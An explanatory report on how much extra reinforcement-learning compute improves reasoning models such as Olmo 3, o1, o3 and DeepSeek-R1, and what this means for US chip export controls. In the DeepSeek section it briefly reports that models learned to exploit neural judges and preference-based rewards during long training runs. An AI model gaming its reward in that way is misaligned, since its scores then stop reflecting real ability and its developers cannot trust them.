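# Returns to reinforcement-learning compute in reasoning models, and what they mean for denying compute

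## Training a reasoning model, and how returns to compute are measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and other leading developers soon followed. Developers train these models in two broad steps. The model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Both steps use compute, meaning processing work on specialised chips, and developers have increased the amount they use for RL very quickly since o1. How much this extra compute improves performance matters to any developer deciding how to use its chips. It also matters to governments, because the United States restricts the chips that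 Chinese developers can obtain.

### From raw text to a checked answer

Most developers disclose little about how they train reasoning models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is an exception: it published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its training is easiest to follow with a single maths problem in hand: what remainder does 7<sup>100</sup> leave on division by 5? (The answer is 1.)

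The model was first pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, academic papers and code. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Two shorter stages followed, one rich in maths and code and the other in long documents. The result is a base model. Given the remainder problem, a base model may solve it or may write a second exam question, because both are likely continuations of the text.

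In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but on a much smaller set of worked examples, whose reasoning it learns to imitate. For the remainder problem, an example might show that 7 leaves remainder 2, that the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 3, 1 in a repeating cycle, and that 100 is a multiple of 4. If a stronger model wrote the examples, this stage is a form of distillation. The Olmo team then added a round of preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

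RL uses only the reference answer, without the worked example. The model writes several complete attempts at the problem, called rollouts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 16 per problem in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Suppose that 4 of the 16 end in the correct answer, "1", and the other 12 do not. A short program compares each final answer with the reference and returns a verifiable reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25, and the Olmo method (a variant of an algorithm called GRPO) credits each rollout with its reward minus that average, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update then makes the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Before the update, the model's pass@1, its chance of being right in one attempt, was about 25% on this problem. Pass@1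 rises over many updates on thousands of problems.

The checker evaluates only the final answer, so a rollout that reached 1 by a lucky guess gets the same reward as one that reached it by reasoning. If all 16 rollouts succeed, or all 16 fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, although generating the attempts took just as much compute. Useful problems are therefore ones that the current model solves some of the time. For their smaller model, Ettinger and colleagues removed every problem that it already solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. Code can also be checked automatically, by running tests, but open-ended conversation cannot, so the team used another language model to score it.

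### Why most RL compute goes into writing

Pretraining uses text that already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens of a document at once, but the model has to write a rollout one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. After each update, the model also has to produce new rollouts, because the old ones no longer show how it behaves. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call this a generate–evaluate–update loop. In measurements they collected from other studies, generation took roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for each step. In their own measurements, it took 49%, rising to 58% when they switched to longer chains of thought.

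Olmo 3 shows the same imbalance in hardware. Its rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team used 160 chips to generate rollouts and 64 to update the model, and the 64 still sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. In this sense, RL compute is mostly inference, the same work chips do when a model answers a user.

### One run, several different shares

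How large is RL next to pretraining? The answer depends heavily on the unit. FLOP counts arithmetic operations, GPU-hours count the time for which chips are occupied, and dollars count what that time costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, link them with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

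Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job uses. Suppose a job requires 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and runs on chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, rented at $2 an hour each. At 30% utilization, it needs about 93,000 GPU-hours and costs $185,000. At 5%, the same job needs 556,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.1 million.

RL is near the low end of that range. A chip must read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, and it then does comparatively little arithmetic with them. In pretraining, it reads them once and applies them to many tokens. Nobody seems to have a firm figure for the resulting utilization. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, and for RL they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

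*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours and energy used in each stage of Olmo 3, so the units can be compared on one model. It does not give FLOP, but they can be reasonably estimated from the token counts. By the usual rule, training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter. Generating a token takes about 2, because a rollout needs only a forward pass, as *mSFT* (2026) also assumes.

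| Basis of comparison | RL as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|
| FLOP, 32B reasoning model | about 0.5% |
| Energy, 32B reasoning model | 7% |
| GPU-hours, 32B reasoning model | 9% |
| GPU-hours, all Olmo 3 models, including experiments and failed runs | 35% |

The FLOP figure leaves out rollouts that the team discarded, but it would stay below 1% even if the team had discarded four for every one it kept. RL's share of GPU-hours is therefore at least nine or ten times its share of FLOPs for the same run. Dollar cost is proportional to GPU-hours if every chip rents at the same price, but prices can differ. If the team had generated its rollouts on chips at $1.50 an hour and done everything else on chips at $3, RL's share of the bill would have dropped from 9% to about 6%.

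The last row of the table reflects a separate choice about whether to count the work before the final run. The Olmo team spent more than 90% of its RL GPU-hours trying out rewards, settings and generation strategies. The comparable share for pretraining was 68.5%. Across whole companies, Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year.

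Published shares for other models need the same care. Khatri and colleagues put the RL behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining, based on GPU-hours. The research group Epoch AI put the RL for its successor, R1, at about 20%, based on estimated FLOP. These figures cover different models and also use different units and assumptions. GPU-hours are probably the most useful unit for assessing chip controls, because a chip shortage limits a developer's chip time, even if the chips do little arithmetic in that time.

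### What "returns" can mean

Researchers often report returns as points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a model scores 40% on a maths test after 1 unit of RL compute, 50% after 10 units, 60% after 100 and 70% after 1,000. Charts of such results nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. The four scores then lie on a straight line, and the return is 10 points per tenfold. But the first 10-point gain took 9 extra units, the next took 90, and the third took 900. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that readers tend to take these lines for healthy, steady progress, when in fact compute must rise exponentially to produce constant gains. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads OpenAI's chart for o1 as a climb from about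 33% to 66% on a maths competition for a hundredfold increase in RL compute, or about 16 points per tenfold.

The ceiling is the score that an RL run would approach with unlimited compute, for a fixed model, task set and algorithm. A run's score can rise quickly and still have a low ceiling, so a method that leads with little compute may fall behind with more. Khatri and colleagues found cases of this. The ceiling also changes if the developer starts from a better base model or uses a different algorithm, so it describes one training setup, not RL in general.

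Returns can also be measured as an exchange rate: how much RL compute it takes to match a gain from another method, such as more pretraining, distillation or longer reasoning when the model is in use. Ord estimates that ten times more RL gave OpenAI's models about the same boost as three times as many tokens per answer. With enough users, RL may still be cheaper despite needing the larger proportional increase, because the developer pays for it once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

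### Why scores flatten

No model can score above 100%, so a score can't keep rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the full curve is typically S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, is fairly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%, and then flattens. Khatri and colleagues fit S-curves to their results partly for this reason.

A model can keep improving while its test score levels off near 100%. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds that a model solves a typical problem on some test. Starting from even odds, its score goes from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The gains shrink from 25 points to 15 to 6, even though the odds triple each time, because the model has fewer failures left to fix. A harder test would still show differences between the later versions. Epoch AI maintains a capability index that combines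 many benchmarks and so isn't capped at 100. The best models' scores on this index rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to nearly 159 in March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro). A shortage of unsolved problems is a less likely explanation when a curve levels off at 60%, because many remain. The cause is then more likely to be a real limit on the model's improvement, or a test with faulty answers.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, does not flatten the way task scores do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure of progress across developers. Using figures that OpenAI published, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But pretraining loss cannot measure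 returns to RL because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the RL stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to RL. Researchers therefore have to measure returns to RL with task scores, despite their tendency to flatten.

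### What chip controls try to do

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The basic aim of such compute denial is to keep a rival's AI, especially its military AI, behind by leaving its developers with fewer or worse chips. How far behind depends on the returns to compute. At 16 points per tenfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's RL compute would trail by about 16 points if everything else were equal. If both were already close to the same ceiling, it would hardly trail at all. Whether the follower can make up the difference by other means depends on the exchange rate. Longer reasoning is one such means, but it also needs chips every time the model runs. Learning from the leader may need far fewer chips because, as Denain and Wu note, a competitor who knows what worked at the frontier could skip much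 of the experimentation, which uses most research compute. The effect of denial also depends on what the denied chips would have been used for. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of the shift towards inference depend crucially on whether developers use it to serve customers or as part of a larger training programme, and RL rollouts are part of training.

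## OpenAI's o1 and o3: the claim that reinforcement learning scales far worse than pretraining

Much of the public evidence on how extra RL compute improves frontier models comes from a few charts that OpenAI released with its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In October 2025 Ord used them to argue that RL uses compute far less efficiently than longer reasoning does, and that the gap with pretraining is even larger. He estimated that RL compute must grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute, and about a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. The 10,000 figure is close to a direct measurement of OpenAI's models. The million figure depends on a conversion rate that is probably too high, and some of the evidence behind it suggests a figure nearer 50,000.

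### Three charts with missing numbers

OpenAI published the first two charts side by side in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). Both plot o1's pass@1 on AIME, a 15-question contest for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rises from about 33% to about 66% with more RL compute in the left-hand chart, and from about 20% to about 80% with more inference compute per problem in the right-hand chart. In each chart, the points lie close to a straight line.

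The compute axes are logarithmic, but OpenAI left the numbers off them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord read each axis as covering a hundredfold range. In a revised version of the essay, he cites a later copy of the charts on which OpenAI printed relative amounts of compute, and these confirm his reading. OpenAI has not released the absolute amounts.

The third chart appeared in the livestream that launched o3 in April 2025. It covers a thousandfold range of training compute for o1 and a further tenfold for o3, and accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over the whole range. The presenters did not say what kind of training compute the axis measures. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that it measures RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around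 25%. If the axis included pretraining, a model with so little compute would probably score very poorly on AIME.

In its written announcement, OpenAI (2025) said that o3 used an additional order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". So o3 also used more reasoning at inference than o1, and the chart does not separate the effect of this from the effect of more training. AIME is also a very small test. Each question is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the whole rise on o1's RL chart amounts to about five more correct answers per exam.

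### From the charts to 10,000

Ord compares only the slopes of the two charts. On the inference chart, o1 gains 60 points over two tenfold increases in compute, or 30 points per increase, compared with about 16.5 on the RL chart. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100 times as much) or four in RL compute (10,000 times as much).

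The rounding affects the estimate slightly. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. The o3 chart, with 62 points over four tenfold increases, gives about 7,400 times. If the lines are the middle of S-curves, as Ord presumes, odds are a better measure than percentage points. Each tenfold increase in inference compute then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, and each tenfold increase in RL compute roughly doubles them. Calculated this way, the multiple is 11,000 for the o1 chart and about 4,500 for the o3 chart. Ord's figure is near the top of this range, but in every version of the calculation RL needs nearly twice as many tenfold increases as inference.

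Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), objected to this step. It pointed out that Ord was reading slopes from a few points on unlabelled axes, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see. The labelled copy of the charts partly answers the complaint about the axes, but the data are still thin because they all come from one company's models on one contest.

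Ord offers two cross-checks. If the slope for RL compute is half the slope for tokens, then ten times more RL compute should improve scores as much as using about three times more tokens (the square root of 10 is 3.2). On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. On two other tests, SWE-bench (repairing real software) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, which would fit if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. But Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the second check assumes what it is meant to test.

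Another weakness of the comparison between o1 and o3 is that o3 may have started from a newer base model, which Ho and Berg consider very possible in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. A better base model would make the extra RL look more productive than it was, so correcting for it would lower Ord's estimate of the returns to RL.

Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues found that an improved training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though their experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3. Because the slope affects an exponent, doubling RL's slope while the inference slope stayed the same would reduce Ord's figure of 10,000 to 100.

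Epoch AI thinks the slope at the frontier has probably improved. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a tiny part of the training bill, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. This is plausible, but Epoch AI does not present a newer frontier curve to support it.

The slope also differs between tests. In OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an early version of o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. If a tenfold increase in RL compute caused the whole gain, the return would be steeper than the 15.5 points per tenfold on AIME. Other changes almost certainly contributed, but a single figure for the return to RL is unlikely to hold across subjects.

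### From 10,000 to a million

Ord's larger claim is that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. He estimates that this increase is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it needs six, or a factor of a million.

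The doubling comes from OpenAI's charts. The factor of 1,000 comes from two older studies, and neither supports it very well. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and varied how large a search the networks could run before each move. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times more compute during play. At that rate, a hundred times more training compute replaces about 225 times (15 × 15) more compute during play, well short of 1,000.

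In the other study, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that for tasks involving sequential reasoning, increasing inference by two to three orders of magnitude could save about two in training. Ord's figure of 1,000 is the top of that range for inference. The study's evidence overlaps with Jones's because Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended his Hex experiment. In their version, weak players could trade about 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, while for strong players the ratio almost reversed.

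*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later checked this with language models. It compared two models on GPQA Diamond, one trained with ten times as much compute as the other. To reach the same score, the model with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens and the other needed 111,300. MIRI describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is very close to Jones's result. Ord had used a wider range in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where a tenfold increase in inference is often worth between half and one order of magnitude of pretraining.

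The table converts each rate into an RL equivalent, keeping Ord's assumption that RL needs exactly twice as many tenfold increases as inference.

| Basis for the exchange rate | Inference worth 100× training | RL worth 100× pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 225× | about 50,000× |
| MIRI, science questions | about 200× | about 43,000× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, sequential reasoning | 100–1,000× | 10,000–1,000,000× |
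| Ord's earlier range | 100–10,000× | 10,000–100,000,000× |
| Ord's estimate of October 2025 | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Another problem with using Hex is that Jones's networks learned by playing against themselves, so his "training compute" was RL compute. In Hex, ten times more RL compute replaced 15 times more compute during play, whereas in OpenAI's models it replaced only three times more inference compute. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pretraining on text, and if it bears on RL at all, it is evidence against Ord's conclusion. Villalobos and Atkinson did study language models, but they wrote in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

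The estimate also extrapolates the RL curve well past its data. OpenAI plotted the 10,000-fold range, but nobody has plotted a millionfold range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both a straight line (on a logarithmic axis) and an S-curve to a set of RL runs. Both fit almost perfectly, but in mathematics their predictions were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and they varied more in coding and planning.

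Even with a smaller number, RL could be a poor substitute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it grows a hundredfold in a little over three years, 50,000-fold in nearly eight and a millionfold in ten. Epoch AI's point about algorithms makes a much bigger difference, because with double the slope and Jones's exchange rate, RL would need only 225 times more compute, or about four years of growth.

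RL compute could grow much faster than this at first because it started so small. Ord supposes that o1's RL raised the total cost of training to 1.01 times that of pretraining, and that o3's tenfold increase in RL raised it to 1.1 times. OpenAI would then have paid about 9% more for training and got the same gain as from tripling the tokens in every answer. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. xAI had apparently reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. In his original essay, Ord expected the other leading developers to get one more tenfold increase cheaply, and in the revision he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

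### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

RL can improve a model in two ways. It can produce better answers of the same length, or it can teach the model to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. Only the longer reasoning increases the compute needed for every answer.

Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the base. He drew a line relating the reasoning model's accuracy to the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far below that line the older model fell. This distance is the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more, up to about 30 times as many tokens.

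| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg had used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split between training and longer reasoning. They estimated how much more pretraining the older model would have needed to match the newer one. Their central estimate was about ten times, with a range of 1 to 100. To isolate the effect of training, they switched off the newer model's extended thinking and credited training with whatever improvement remained. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord counts the benefit of those tokens as longer reasoning. His method separates the effects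 more cleanly, at least for these two models. Both analyses depend on the guess that Anthropic did not improve the base model. If it did, the true gain from RL at equal length would be even smaller than Ord's figures.

RL matters more than the table might suggest. Claude 3.5 probably could not have gained 45 points on the mock AIME just by writing 30 times as much, because RL made the extra writing useful. The split shows where a developer's costs will fall, but not what would happen if the developer skipped the RL training.

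Inference compute can't always substitute for RL compute. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the efficient choice when a model can solve a problem by thinking longer. But it adds that RL also lets models do things that no amount of inference could achieve before, including many long software tasks.

OpenAI's entries for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, come close to such a case. OpenAI trained o1 further with RL on coding problems and had the resulting system write 10,000 candidate programs for each part of each problem. A hand-built procedure then chose the 50 submissions allowed per problem. The system scored 213 points out of 600, and it passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 only when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions. A later model, o3, scored 396 within the normal limit, using about 1,000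 candidates per problem and a very simple selection rule. It had fresher training data and may have written longer attempts, so the gain did not come from RL compute alone. Still, OpenAI found that o3 had learned to do some of what the hand-built procedure did, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check a faster one.

The return to inference compute also depends on how a developer uses it. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts added only 5 or 6 points, compared with 30 points per tenfold increase in compute on the inference chart. Starting from 74% leaves less room to improve, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Ord's favourable exchange rate for inference applies to longer chains of thought and may not apply to many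 parallel attempts.

Ord concludes that further progress will bring high costs per use. Epoch AI replies that these costs don't last. It roughly estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

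This reply concerns how long a capability stays expensive, not the slope of the RL curve. That duration matters a good deal to a follower. A developer a year behind the frontier might match the leader's year-old capabilities with only a fifth to a tenth of the leader's original spending on inference. But part of this drop in cost comes from newer chips, which a developer under export controls may be unable to buy. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained on a stronger model's answers tend to look better on benchmarks than they are, so the true decline may be slower.

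### Does one bit per attempt mean little learning?

Ord thinks the poor slope fits a more basic weakness of RL that he had described a few weeks earlier in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model is trained on the correct next token at every position. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, but late in pretraining the model can predict most of that from context, so only about 3 bits are new. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model receives at most one bit for a whole rollout. For a 10,000-token rollout, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, Ord puts the gap at around a millionfold.

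One bit is the most that a pass-or-fail reward can carry, and the real amount depends on how often the model succeeds. Dwarkesh Patel's *Bits per sample* sets out the formulas. If *p* is the chance of success, then

information from being shown the answer = −log₂ *p*

information from pass or fail = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5, being shown the answer and getting a pass-or-fail result each provide one bit. At *p* = 0.01, being shown the answer provides 6.6 bits and a pass-or-fail result only 0.08, because failure was already very likely. In the earlier example, where a model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, each result provides about 0.8 bits, so the batch provides 13. If the rollouts average 10,000 tokens, pretraining on the same total of 160,000 tokens would provide around 480,000 bits.

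The calculation is sound, but as Ord acknowledges, it measures the amount of information and not its value. A hasty comment on a discussion board contains many bits, but a model gains very little by learning its exact wording, whereas a success-or-failure signal is nearly always relevant to the task. Beren Millidge expands on this in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay he labels as speculative. He notes that RL often produces strong gains within ten updates, which would be basically impossible in pretraining. His best evidence is a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts. That method gets a signal from every token, so the bit count implies it should easily outperform RL, but in practice it does worse. Millidge argues that most of those per-token signals have nothing to do with whether the attempt succeeded,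 and that they drown out the ones that do.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) tests this more directly. It restricted RL to a very small set of adjustable parameters, so that everything the model learned had to fit in a file that was often under one kilobyte. Performance often came close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all the parameters. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which 8,000 rollouts could in principle supply at one bit each. The method worked less well with supervised training or with small models.

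Nobody could fit the ability to do mathematics into a kilobyte, so the large model must have had most of it already, and RL made a small adjustment that brought it out. A few bits can therefore be very valuable if the model has already learned most of the ability in pretraining. But Millidge and Patel both accept that RL cannot teach a model something it almost never gets right.

The bit count also doesn't explain the slope on OpenAI's charts. If RL always extracted one ten-thousandth as much information from each FLOP as pretraining does, it would need 10,000 times the compute to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase would add as many points as it does in pretraining. On a logarithmic axis, the curve would move to the right and keep its slope. The slope would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on, which could happen if rollouts grew longer. If rollout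 length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many updates. That would halve the slope, and a developer could counter it by limiting rollout length.

Ord's best guess is that RL improves a model less broadly because it provides so little information. Pretraining on the whole internet improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 at thousands of things that OpenAI never aimed for, while RL mostly improves performance on the tasks in the training set. Benchmark results show broader gains from RL than this suggests. When Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. A creative-writing test and a test of guessing where a photograph was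 taken were among those that barely improved. But Ho and Berg caution that benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, the kind of task that RL trains on.

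## DeepSeek-R1 and its successors: strong reasoning from a small reinforcement-learning budget

OpenAI has not released the absolute amount of RL compute used to train o1, but DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, has published the GPU-hours for R1, a reasoning model of similar ability released in January 2025. Training R1 from an existing base model took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5.5% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain that base. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $294,000, excluding the base model, failed experiments and most of the work on data. By December 2025, DeepSeek had raised its RL spending to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

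### Reinforcement learning without worked examples

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The researchers skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

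A rollout earned one reward for a correct final answer (or for code that passed its tests) and another for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. The team did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long runs. Each update used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so the model generated about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 updates.

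Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking a majority vote among 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The rollouts grew to thousands of tokens. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, then spiked after update 8,000.

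Some of this growth in length came from a change the team made at update 8,200, when it doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Both the score and the average length then jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from letting the model use more inference compute, and the AIME curve doesn't separate this from the effect of more training. Epoch AI describes R1's accuracy as rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. But later updates used longer rollouts and so took more compute, so returns to compute diminished faster than returns to updates.

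The gains also depended on problem difficulty. On the MATH competition problems, accuracy at the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy at the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

R1-Zero learned without worked examples during RL, but DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that the pretraining data for its base model, V3, contained a significant volume of reasoning. It says this let the model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it collected these through ordinary web crawling and did not add them on purpose, but it accepts that V3 may have learned indirectly from stronger models. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a little RL can bring out a lot of reasoning ability, but much weaker evidence that RL created that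 ability.

### What the full pipeline added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and the model was poor at tasks such as writing. To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base and trained R1 in four stages. The table shows pass@1 on AIME and GPQA Diamond, a rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces, and a score on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

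| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| 2. RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| 4. RL on reasoning and general tasks (R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

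R1's pipeline added only about 2 points to R1-Zero's mathematics score, and R1 scored 4 points lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. The pipeline mostly made the model more useful and more pleasant to use. In the last stage, the team used rewards based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training on them led the model to exploit the reward.

In stage 3, the team fine-tuned the V3 base afresh instead of continuing from the stage 2 model, using examples written mostly by the stage 2 model and filtered by the team. Surprisingly, the resulting model beat the stage 2 model by 4 points on AIME without any RL of its own. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates this dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, so training on it takes negligible compute. Once RL has produced a good reasoner, other models can therefore acquire much of its ability with little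 compute. DeepSeek used the same examples to train a set of smaller models.

R1 came close to o1, which scored higher on 6 of the 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek compared them. o1's clearest advantage was in factual recall, where it answered 47% of the questions on SimpleQA correctly and R1 answered 30%. R1 was also only slightly better than V3 at repairing real software. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little RL on such repairs because testing them takes a long time. The small RL budget produced strong results mainly on tasks where a program could check answers quickly.

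### Two estimates of the same run

Two estimates of RL compute as a share of pretraining compute, 20% and 3.75%, both describe R1-Zero's run. Epoch AI based the 20% figure on its calculation of about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for RL, made before DeepSeek had published any GPU-hours, and later quoted 20% as the figure for R1. Khatri and colleagues based the 3.75% figure on 100,000 GPU-hours.

DeepSeek's figures support the lower share. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours. That is 3.8% of the 2,664,000 GPU-hours that V3's pretraining took on the same type of chip, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

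A simple check shows that Epoch AI's FLOP figure is probably too high. Nvidia's H100, which the H800 closely resembles in arithmetic speed, can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed,

101,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second ≈ 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

This is only 60% of the estimate, even assuming every chip ran at full speed for the whole run. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the limit would be 7.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and the chips would have had to average 84% utilization to reach the estimate. Epoch AI calculated about 23% utilization for V3's pretraining, and utilization in RL is usually lower.

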